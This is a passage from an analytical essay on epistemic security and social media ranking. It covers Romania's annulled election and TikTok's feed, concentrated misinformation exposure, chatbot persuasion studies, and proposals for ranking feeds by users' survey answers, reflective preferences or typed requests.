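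Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, and the academic Natalie Martin apply the idea to democracy in ordinary times. In *Verification, deliberation, accountability* (2025), they argue that a democracy needs people to be able to establish what is true, reason together and hold power to account. These three functions work in a healthy democracy. In a hollow one, the forms survive without the results, and in a disordered one they serve the opposite purpose, with propaganda replacing verification and scapegoating replacing accountability. According to The Ecologist's *Speaking truth to power*, Higgins's example of hollowness is Britain's Leveson inquiry into the press, which he thinks produced little beyond a report.

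Higgins and Martin think platforms' algorithmic incentives speed up the decline, along with crises and bad actors. Their framework helps explain why the experiments on affective polarization cannot settle whether feeds harm democracy, since people could feel warmer toward their opponents while losing the ability to check what a minister tells them. But the framework relies heavily on judgement, so two observers could easily disagree about whether a country is healthy or hollow. It also requires citizens to trust the three functions, even though citizens can trust a dishonest broadcaster.

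### Information integrity and cognitive security

According to *Epistemic security*, a guide from GFMD, a network of media development groups, information integrity concerns the quality of content, while epistemic security concerns whether the system that produces knowledge stays trustworthy. In practice the terms overlap. For example, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, writes of the integrity of whole "information ecosystems".

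The concept of cognitive security comes from the military study of information warfare. In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, Buzzell (2023) defines it as extending national security interests to the information environment, with the immediate aim of defending against hostile operations.

The Metro Bank rumour would raise different questions under each term. Someone concerned with information integrity would ask whether the messages were accurate. A cognitive security officer would ask whether a hostile state had sent them. For epistemic security, the main question is whether a worried customer could find a reliable answer in time and would believe it, whoever started the rumour. Epistemic security is more useful for studying feeds because it covers honest mistakes as well as attacks, and a feed can do harm that nobody intended.

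### How a recommender can fail

A recommender system works mainly at the distribution stage, where it influences which findings people come across and which signs of popularity they see beside them. It can fail because of ordinary optimisation, because outsiders game the ranking, or because an owner or state steers it.

Optimising a feed for engagement can undermine epistemic security even when nobody intends harm. Suppose that during a banking scare one user posts that the cash machines are empty, while the central bank posts a careful statement. If the model predicts more replies to the user's post, the engagement formula ranks that post first, because it has no term for truth. Posters who learn what spreads can make the problem worse.

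Outsiders game the ranking when they create engagement that the system counts as real interest, for instance by coordinating accounts or paying people to promote a message without disclosing the payment. The system then works as designed, but on misleading data. Platforms can remove fake networks or give less weight to signals that are easy to fake. However, real supporters also coordinate, and treating them as fraudulent would suppress ordinary campaigning.

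An owner can steer a feed by changing its weights, its filters or the data it learns from, and a state can steer it by pressuring the owner. Steering may serve a good purpose, as with Meta's emergency measures around the 2020 US election, which may have reduced the spread of untrustworthy news. But the same controls would let an owner favour a candidate, and users would probably not notice.

The three failures can look identical on the screen. A politician may dominate a feed because people enjoy his videos, because somebody paid for fake engagement, or because the company promoted him. The first would call for a different ranking objective, the second for better detection of manipulation, and the third for limits on the owner's power.

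### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent who had not polled well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result on December 2, the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign two days later, and on December 6 the court unanimously annulled the whole election (European Court of Human Rights, *Călin Georgescu against Romania*, 2025).

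The Constitutional Court found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that misused platforms' algorithms. His campaign material lacked the labels that Romanian law requires, and he had declared zero spending, which contradicted the intelligence notes (ruling summarised in Dobrescu, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, 2025). Georgescu then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his main complaint because the right he invoked covers elections to a legislature and Romania's president is not part of one. It did not weigh the evidence of manipulation, so its decision supports neither side on that point.

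There is fairly good evidence that TikTok's feed favoured Georgescu. The campaign group Global Witness tested the feed and found that it showed much more content for him than for his rival Elena Lasconi. Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, considers it an open question how much of the difference came from malign actors and how much from ordinary user behaviour. Georgescu's supporters also organised on Telegram, which is not necessarily illegal.

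There is also evidence of manipulation, but its scale is uncertain. TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024 (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). We can infer little from that number about how many people saw the networks' posts or voted differently because of them. Romanian authorities also alleged that bot networks had amplified massive disinformation campaigns.

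The European Court of Human Rights does not include Russia in its list of the grounds for the annulment, although many accounts of the case focus on Russia. Albert wrote that the annulment ruling rested partly on intelligence findings about Russian operations. In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun, said that Russian influence was not the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). This leaves open whether Russia interfered.

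Outsiders have had little means of checking. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) notes that journalists had to collect TikTok data from outside the company, and that the intelligence agencies did not make clear how they had investigated the platform. The European Commission, which can demand internal documents, opened a case in December 2024 to examine whether TikTok had properly managed election risks, including manipulation of its recommender system (European Commission's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024)). In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish the results of its investigations into platforms (Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026)). The TikTok case was still open in October 2026, with no finding against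 the company.

Nobody has shown how many votes the feed changed. Researchers would need to know who saw the promoted videos and how those people would otherwise have voted, and no experiment was running at the time. The court could still find that the campaign had broken rules on labelling and funding, because that did not require estimating how many voters were persuaded. Lawyers disagree about whether these breaches justified cancelling an election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the decision extreme and notes that the same court had declined to annul the first round four days earlier.

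### Who controls TikTok's algorithm

In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. The government argued that China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans and to secretly manipulate what they saw.

A federal appeals court accepted both arguments and upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on December 6, 2024. The government acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had forced TikTok to manipulate content in the United States, though it said the company had censored content elsewhere at China's demand. The Supreme Court also upheld the law, in January 2025, but relied on the risk to data. The courts established that Congress could act on these risks, but neither found that China had manipulated the American feed.

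In January 2026 a joint venture took over responsibility for TikTok's American data and algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The venture said it would retrain the recommender on American users' data. Within days some users alleged that it was suppressing posts critical of President Trump, whose allies include Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison. TikTok blamed technical problems after a power failure at a data centre. A user whose view counts suddenly drop cannot easily tell suppression from a technical fault.

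A change of owner makes it harder for one government to steer a feed but may make it easier for another. Retraining also complicates any test for steering, because a model that learns from different data will recommend different videos even if nobody has a political aim. Audits had already found opposite political tilts on TikTok at different times. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that such audits are hard to reproduce and their findings soon go out of date. To establish that a feed was steered, investigators would probably need internal records of what the company changed and why.

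### Most people see little misinformation

Critics of this approach point out that ordinary users rarely encounter false news. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg and colleagues, 2019) linked Twitter accounts to American voter records and found that 1% of people accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. The study of Google search found a similar pattern for visits to unreliable sites. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research and concludes that exposure is low on average and concentrated among people strongly motivated to seek out such material.

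This is good evidence against the claim that feeds show the average citizen large amounts of misinformation. It also weakens the case that ranking is the main cause of exposure, since the people who see the most misinformation often seek it out.

Concentrated exposure is less reassuring in a crisis. In a country with 50 million adults, 1% is half a million people, and far fewer can start a riot. Budak and colleagues want platforms held accountable for what the most exposed people see, because they think the risk of harm is greatest there. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024) that 2,107 people, about 0.3% of their sample of American voters, shared 80% of the sample's fake news during the 2020 election, and that 5.2% of registered voters on the platform followed at least one of them.

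These studies also count links to sites with a record of publishing falsehoods, so they miss false rumours that people write in their own words and true facts that mislead, such as the fall in Metro Bank's share price. They provide little evidence about trust either, because someone who never visits unreliable sites may still have come to doubt all the reliable ones.

### Scenarios are not measurements

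A scenario can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how likely the crisis is or how much a feed would contribute. Seger argues that the method has a good record because earlier exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling the riots that followed the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (distillations/constellations, 2026) reports that one of the scenarios, developed in 2018, was a pandemic with disinformation about its origin.

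That is some evidence that the participants understood how rumours affect a health emergency. It is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because the six scenarios covered a wide range of familiar dangers and had no probabilities that could be scored later. A fair test would also count the plausible crises that never happened.

Defenders of scenarios can reply that fire drills are useful even though nobody knows when a fire will happen. A scenario may reveal that nobody is responsible for correcting a false report at the weekend, which is worth knowing however likely the crisis is. But scenarios are a poor basis for choosing between costly remedies, because that choice requires measurements.

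*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) suggests several measures of epistemic security, including correction latency (the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic), how much people's beliefs or behaviour change in a controlled test of manipulation, and the effort it takes to verify a claim, including the burden on honest people whose genuine material gets flagged. A platform could calculate some of these now. If a false report reaches a million people and its correction reaches 200,000 of them within a day, the number who missed the correction, 800,000, indicates the danger better than the number of false posts the platform deleted. These measures are still proposals, and a community can agree quickly on the wrong answer.

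### Security as a licence to control speech

A government that treats beliefs as a security matter may claim the right to manage them. Some of the 2020 recommendations carry this risk. CSER's examples include penalties for knowingly spreading false information and certificates for responsible information sources. Whoever issues the certificates would have power over the press, and a government under criticism would have a motive to use that power.

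Buzzell reports that some people consider any domestic intervention of this kind inherently illiberal. One reason is that nobody knows in advance which views will prove correct, so a free society lets people debate them. Officials may also mistake ordinary scepticism for the result of a hostile campaign, since people may doubt official statements in either case.

Events in Romania give this worry some support. Shortly after the first round, 21 Romanian civil society groups criticised TikTok, the Commission and the national regulator for doing too little, but they also condemned the authorities' haphazard attempts to restrict online speech, which they said had damaged trust in the rule of law. The authorities later barred Georgescu from the rerun. Someone who already believed that the establishment would never let an outsider win could take all this as confirmation, much as members of the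 echo chambers Nguyen describes take outside criticism as confirmation of their beliefs. An intervention meant to protect trust in elections can therefore reduce it, even if the court's findings were correct.

Buzzell compares false information to pollution and would rather address its causes than filter it out afterwards, even if that means interfering more with the systems involved. On this view, a government might fund local reporting or change platforms' incentives for what they promote, without deciding which posts are true. GFMD also recommends independent oversight and sunset clauses, which make special powers expire unless a legislature renews them. These safeguards reduce the danger, but they work best where courts and the press are already independent. Choosing what to fund or promote also remains political.

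### Persuasion by feeds and by chatbots

AI chatbots give owners and states another possible way to influence opinion. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

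Hidden persuasion by a chatbot was far weaker than open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

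For comparison, after seven weeks on X's ranked feed, people's agreement with Republican priorities was 4.7 points higher than that of people who stayed on the chronological feed. The studies used different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable. X may have had more effect than the covert chatbot because its users saw political posts all the time, while the chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up.

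The effect on a whole society depends on reach as well as strength. If 2% of voters had an open conversation with a chatbot that moved them 21 points, average opinion would shift by 0.42 points. A feed that moved 60% of voters by one point would shift it by 0.6. AI can also produce material for feeds. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) reports a warning from the Turing Institute's security centre that people already use AI tools to spread disinformation after terror attacks and similar crises. A recommender may then show this disinformation to people who would never have opened a conversation with the chatbot that wrote it.

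## Ranking by what users endorse on reflection

A platform can change which posts its feed promotes without deciding which are true. One proposal is to rank by reflective preference, or what users would endorse after thinking it over, instead of by what they click on and watch. Platforms that try this ask some users about individual posts or videos and predict how everyone else would answer.

### A user with two selves

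Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use a mathematical model to explain why the content users watch can be a poor guide to what they want. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. Like the host, the platform in the model wants its users to be happy but sees only how much they consume.

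The user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each video the impulsive self reacts first, and if the video tempted it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, allowing for the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste. The outcome depends on four quantities:

- v, the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested
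- W, the value of spending the same time on something else
- q, the chance after each video that the reflective self still wants more
- p, the chance that a video tempts the impulsive self into watching another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness"

A visit has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1 / (1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that it gets nothing from the videos, but the user keeps watching for as long as each one tempts the impulsive self. This adds p / (1 − p) videos on average, and each costs the user W. The expected totals are:

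videos watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten videos on average. The platform then makes its videos more tempting but no better.

| Temptation (p) | Videos watched | Net value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
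| 0.50 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how tempting its feed is, the feed with the most watch time always leaves the user with a net value of zero. Watch time can rise by half as the value to the user falls to that point. If the feed then becomes slightly more tempting, the user quits "cold turkey", which would confuse a company that had seen engagement rise with every earlier increase.

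The platform cannot detect the problem from watch time alone. If it had instead made its videos interesting for longer, so that the reflective self wanted 13, the user would also have watched 13 videos, but with a net value of 6.5 rather than 2.

### When watch time is still a good guide

According to another of their proofs, the most-watched feed can differ from the best one in only two ways. It may be more tempting, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer with less valuable material, such as a series of long instructional videos when one short video would be enough.

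Maximising watch time therefore works well when no video is very tempting and all are about equally valuable. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every video's value is within 0.01 of 1.5, and the best possible feed would keep the user watching for ten videos. That feed is worth about 5 to the user, and the feed that maximises watch time is worth at most 0.37 less.

Temptation is not always bad either, since funny videos may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching. If v rises by half of any increase in p, the user in the example is best off when p is about 0.55, with a net value of 6.5. But watch time keeps growing until p reaches about 0.9, where the net value is again zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until p reaches about 0.55.

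The model leaves out some of what makes real feeds difficult, such as preference shift, in which watching changes the user's tastes. But there is evidence that people have the conflict the model describes. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day.

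Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that engagement ranking will tend to serve users' impulses even if nobody intends it to, because models learn to predict fast emotional reactions more easily than considered judgements. Fast reactions are more frequent and more alike from person to person. This is plausible, but Lerman does not measure how much easier they are to predict.

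### Asking about single videos

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out whether engagement is a reliable measure of value to users. A platform could ask people after each visit how worthwhile it was, and check whether longer visits score higher. But this test can miss a problem. In the example with p at 0.75, visits of more than about six videos become more worthwhile the longer they last, because a long visit usually means that the reflective self stayed interested. Asking people how many videos they had wanted to watch would work better, because they would say ten when they had actually watched 13.

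Many platforms go further and put survey answers into the ranking itself. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a day-long workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used item-level surveys. These are questions about one post or video, such as whether it was worth the user's time. The platform shows the question to a small random sample of users, trains a model to predict the answers from data it already holds, and applies the model to every user and every item. It then adds the prediction to the ranking score:

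score = engagement score + weight × predicted answer

Suppose an angry clip has an engagement score of 0.42 and a 30% predicted chance that the user will call it worthwhile, while a cooking lesson has a score of 0.30 and a 70% chance. If the feed ranks items by adding the engagement score to that predicted chance multiplied by a weight, the lesson ranks first only when the weight is above 0.3. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys while giving them too little weight to change the ranking.

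Besides asking a better question, surveys can represent users more evenly than clicks do. A small fraction of users produces most of the engagement on a platform, but a random survey is as likely to select someone who rarely engages as someone who engages often.

Predicting the answers is hard. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers. If predictions and answers are both roughly bell-shaped, users would rate the tenth of videos with the highest predictions only about 0.35 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.75 for a perfect predictor. Such a weak predictor is still useful across billions of recommendations, but it is often wrong about how a particular person will rate a particular video.

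The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and people almost always choose one of the top two options on a five-point scale. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding". Users also answer differently when asked whether a post made them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry.

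Companies can exploit this sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform could test wordings until it found an innocuous question whose answers would justify a controversial demotion. They cite former employees who say that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but in that case the survey served partly to present the company's own judgement as that of its users.

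### Meta's interest survey for Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports results from Facebook's short-video feed. Each day a random share of viewing sessions includes the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and trains a small model to predict them. Many of the model's inputs are predictions the main ranking system has already made.

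| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos judged a match that users agreed were a match (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of all matching videos identified (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Judgements that were correct overall (accuracy) | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Users said that more than half of the videos Meta's earlier rules identified as matching their interests did not match them. The new model is still wrong about more than a third of the videos it selects.

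Meta then ranked videos with high predicted interest higher and those with low predicted interest lower. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure. Because ratings improved too, better videos are a more likely explanation for the rise in engagement than a more tempting feed.

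However, Meta judged the result by the same survey question it had used to train the model, and that question measures interest rather than endorsement. Someone trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a video about betting matched their interests very well. The test shows that a platform can predict survey answers and use them to improve its ratings, but it is weaker evidence that the feed came closer to what users would want on reflection.

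### Choosing a question because it predicts return

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who all work at Meta, looked for the survey question that best predicts whether a user will come back. They compared three questions on a large social media platform in 18 countries, with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They then tested whether adding a user's answer improved a model that used past behaviour to predict whether the user would return the next day.

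| Question added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. The researchers built a model to predict answers to that question and used the predictions to adjust the ranking. A video got a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76%. If the chance was below 38%, the video got a penalty that grew as the chance fell. Videos in between kept their ordinary score.

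In a 14-day experiment, "not interested" clicks fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra session in every 3,300. So small a rise isn't surprising, despite the five-point gain in prediction, because people who like a platform tend to say they will return and then do so, whichever video the survey asked about. Showing them more videos like it need not bring them back more often.

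The question about returning also asks what users expect to do, which may differ from what they endorse. The party guest could honestly say they were very likely to eat more chips without endorsing it. The "worth your time" question comes closer to asking for a reflective judgement, but a company that chose survey questions by how well they predicted whether users would return would discard it.

This doesn't mean that ranking by "worth your time" would lose users. Bakhshi and colleagues tested whether one answer about one video helped to predict a person's behaviour, not how ranking the whole feed by such answers would affect that behaviour. The question about interests didn't improve their predictions either, yet Meta reports that ranking by it improved retention on Reels.

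Retention has some merit as a goal. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a visit is better evidence of value than a long session. But a return visit shows only that the feed is worth enough to bring the user back. In the worked example, the user returns to both the feed worth 5 and the feed worth 1, so a company that looked only at return visits could not tell them apart. Real users differ, so the worse feed would lose some of them. However, many people open an app out of habit, in which case the impulsive self may have decided to visit.

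### Measuring long-term user value

Short experiments can also mislead about retention. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook test that removed some quality terms, such as the penalty for clickbait, from the ranking of a random group's feeds. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the rank of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Both tests concerned quality scores rather than surveys, but they are reason to distrust a 14-day result in either direction. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their 14-day result does not establish any longer-run value to users.

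The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes a standard that does not depend on retention. It defines long-term user value by people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences, and says that a platform claiming to serve these must show evidence of what users have explicitly said they want. The best evidence comes from settings that users have chosen for themselves. Where few people use those settings, a platform can look at which accounts users follow, run surveys, or use the survey answers to predict what other users would say. It could also ask small groups of users to deliberate at length about what the feed should favour.

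By this standard, a survey about whether people expect to return would be weak evidence, because people can expect to return without wanting to. The institute's use of follows is open to question, since the experiment on X found that ranking changed which accounts people followed. A list of follows may therefore reflect what the feed promoted as well as what the user wanted.

The institute also recommends that outsiders survey users about regret and loss of self-control to check a platform's claims. This is sensible, especially because the company would not choose the question, but the survey results would be a poor target to optimize a feed for. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who never open the app regret no time on it, and that the feed with the least regret may not be the most valuable.

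Ranking changes barely affect users' answers when surveys ask about the whole experience instead of single items. In 2018 Facebook made one of its largest ranking changes, to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Platforms rely on surveys about single items partly because ranking can change those answers.

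### Whether people mean what they say

When asked about their interests, people may describe the reader they would like to be. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests that users of a mobile news app had selected with the articles they opened between January and June 2026. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. That is only 15 percentage points higher than the 62% Park found after pairing each user with somebody else's stated interests. The 62% is high because many people choose the same popular categories.

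Park also compared each person's stated interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. Someone who chose politics, sport and technology but mostly read about politics, crime and celebrities would score 1/5, or 0.20. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 for the shuffled pairs. Stated interests therefore carry some information, but they miss most of the variety in what people read.

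The gap can't all be attributed to temptation. About 65% of the clicks came from headline sections of the app, so people may have read about crime because the headlines were about crime. Many users had also clicked on only a few articles, and the overlap rose to 0.31 among those with at least ten clicks.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied the quality of news sources rather than news topics. They gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more than with low-quality ones.

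The researchers kept only people who showed a gap, so the study cannot be used to estimate how common the gap is. Their definition of a gap was also generous, since participants qualified if they engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of post one coin or none. One coin is only slightly less than the 1.25 coins each post would have received in an even split. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 qualified.

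In interviews, participants built feeds for an imaginary user from a set of 15 posts. They put reliable sources near the top and included about as much political variety as a feed sorted by engagement. By contrast, re-ranking by stated preference on Twitter had raised the share of like-minded content. People may be more even-handed when they design a feed for somebody else with a researcher watching. Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly so that participants would feel less pressure to give respectable answers about themselves, but participants still faced pressure to design a respectable feed.

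These studies raise more doubt about interests that people declare in advance than about surveys on individual items. Someone who has just watched a video is judging an experience, so they have less room to be aspirational than someone who ticks "science" when installing an app. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* suggests, from an experiment with 6,488 people, that aspirations can also be worth serving.

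Low response rates are a more serious problem for item-level surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as scarce but accurate, on the grounds that they directly reflect a user's true satisfaction. But the people who answer may not be representative of all viewers. Suppose half of a platform's viewers are absorbed in scrolling and half are relaxed. Of the absorbed viewers, 2% answer the survey and 40% would call their video worthwhile, while of the relaxed viewers, 6% answer and 70% would. The survey would put satisfaction at 62.5%, when the true figure is 55%.

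Bakhshi and colleagues gave more weight to answers from groups that rarely reply, based on age, region and activity. This corrects for differences that the platform records, but not for people's state of mind, and those acting on impulse may be the least likely to stop for a question.

Posters can also game predicted survey answers. They would struggle to fake real answers because they cannot choose who gets a survey, but Meta's survey model relies on predictions of ordinary engagement. If videos that people save tend to get good survey answers, posters could urge viewers to save their videos, which would raise the predicted answers without making the videos better. New surveys would eventually expose this if the platform kept collecting them and retrained the model often.

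### The argument from second-order desires

The philosophical case for reflective preferences draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, such as wishing not to want one. In Frankfurt's view, a smoker who has both desires and gives in is estranged from himself, because he is acting on a desire he doesn't identify with. Brown argues that ranking feeds by behaviour frustrates people's second-order desires by design.

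His argument builds on the economist Amartya Sen's point, made in the 1970s, that observers cannot infer preferences from choices alone. Somebody watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed. Likewise, a user who stops on a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, been drawn in despite thinking such videos are a waste of time, or been distracted by someone talking to her. The platform records the same twelve seconds in every case. This is a strong argument for asking users what they want as well as observing their behavior, but it does not show that their answers should take priority.

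One reason for doubt is that asking people about a preference can create it. In Brown's example, an unhappy lawyer realises she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she will always practise law. If preferences can form this way, the company that writes the survey helps form them. Brown accepts this but thinks some of the resulting desires suit a person better than others, and that self-knowledge helps people tell which.

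Users' behaviour can also reveal something they have missed on reflection. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian and bisexual themes. A feed that gave her only what she asked for might never have shown her these. Brown suggests that platforms could tell users about such patterns in their behaviour and ask whether they want more.

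### The charge of paternalism

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences. They choose to treat the reflective set as the real one, and critics can reasonably ask why. A nurse who watches silly videos for an hour after a night shift may say in a survey that she would rather have read a novel. That may be true, but she may also be repeating what other people admire, and the videos may have been the rest she needed. A platform that replaced them with book reviews would be choosing one of her conflicting preferences over the other.

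Every ranking, including engagement ranking, favours some of a person's desires over others. In the two-selves model, a platform that maximises watch time gives the impulsive self more and more control over how long the user stays. The charge of paternalism is therefore not enough by itself to justify keeping engagement ranking. Using the nurse's own answers also seems less paternalistic than applying a company's idea of good television.

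That defence is weaker for the great majority of users, who never answered a survey. Their feeds change according to how a model predicts they would answer, based largely on other people's answers. The correlation between predictions and actual answers is about 0.2, so the model will often be wrong about them, and they will not know that it made a prediction. The company also decides whether to ask about interest, time well spent or the good of the world, and each question would produce a different feed.

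The charge would be much weaker if users could see the adjustment and turn it off. However, the screen-time limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment were hard to override, which may be why they worked. An off switch that users could reach at any moment would respect their freedom but might do little to protect them from their own impulses.

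## Letting users tell the feed what they want

A platform that ranks by survey answers has to guess the answers of most of its users, who didn't take the survey. It could instead let each user say what they want and rank their feed to match. Platforms have long offered crude versions of this, such as a "not interested" button or a list of muted words. Language models allow more precise requests, because they can judge whether a post is respectful or whether one film has the mood of another.

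### Turning a request into a score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the usual ranking formula:

score = ordinary score + weight × match with the request

The match is an estimate of how satisfied the user would be with an item, given their request. A request can be as loose as "I want to see respectful posts with a different perspective than mine".

The simplest way to estimate the match is to ask a language model about every item. With ten million items and a thousand people making requests at once, that would take ten billion judgements. Re-ranking only the posts the platform has already picked, as researchers' browser extensions do, takes much less computation. But someone who asks for long history videos will get none if the platform picked none.

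CTRL-Rec does the computationally intensive judging in advance. The researchers had one language model invent requests that users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, might make, and had another rate how well randomly chosen films met them. They then used 220,000 of these ratings to train a pair of models that turn requests and films into lists of numbers. Comparing a request's list with a film's, as X compares lists when it searches for candidate posts, gives roughly the rating that the second language model would have given.

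The system computes the films' lists once and stores them, so each new request needs only one new list. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with ten million items and a thousand requests, this is at least 100 million times more efficient than asking the language model directly. The method is fast enough to use in the search for candidates, so a request can affect which items are considered as well as their order.

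They tested the system on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using both the filters and typed requests. The first four rows use a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Filters only | Filters and requests |
|---|---|---|
| Able to express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Easy to control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
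| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort required | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in films marked "Interested" were not statistically significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that requests improved satisfaction without reducing engagement, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest drop. The participants were also film enthusiasts with a definite task, whereas someone who opens a feed while waiting for a bus may have no request in mind. Film is also an easy subject because language models' training data covers most well-known films, while a new post may have little information available beyond its own text.

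The researchers ranked films once by predicted engagement and once by how well they matched the user's request, then combined the two positions with a weight of 0.995 on the match. If engagement got the remaining 0.005, one place in the match ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. A company could give requests too little weight to change the ranking much, as it could with survey answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could let users set this weight themselves.

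### Ranking by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let people steer their X feeds with the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit. A language model, GPT-4o, scores each post on every value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The researchers checked these scores against human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical rater's scores differed from the other raters' average by 1.07. The model is therefore about as reliable as one person, but people often disagree about which values a post expresses.

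The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

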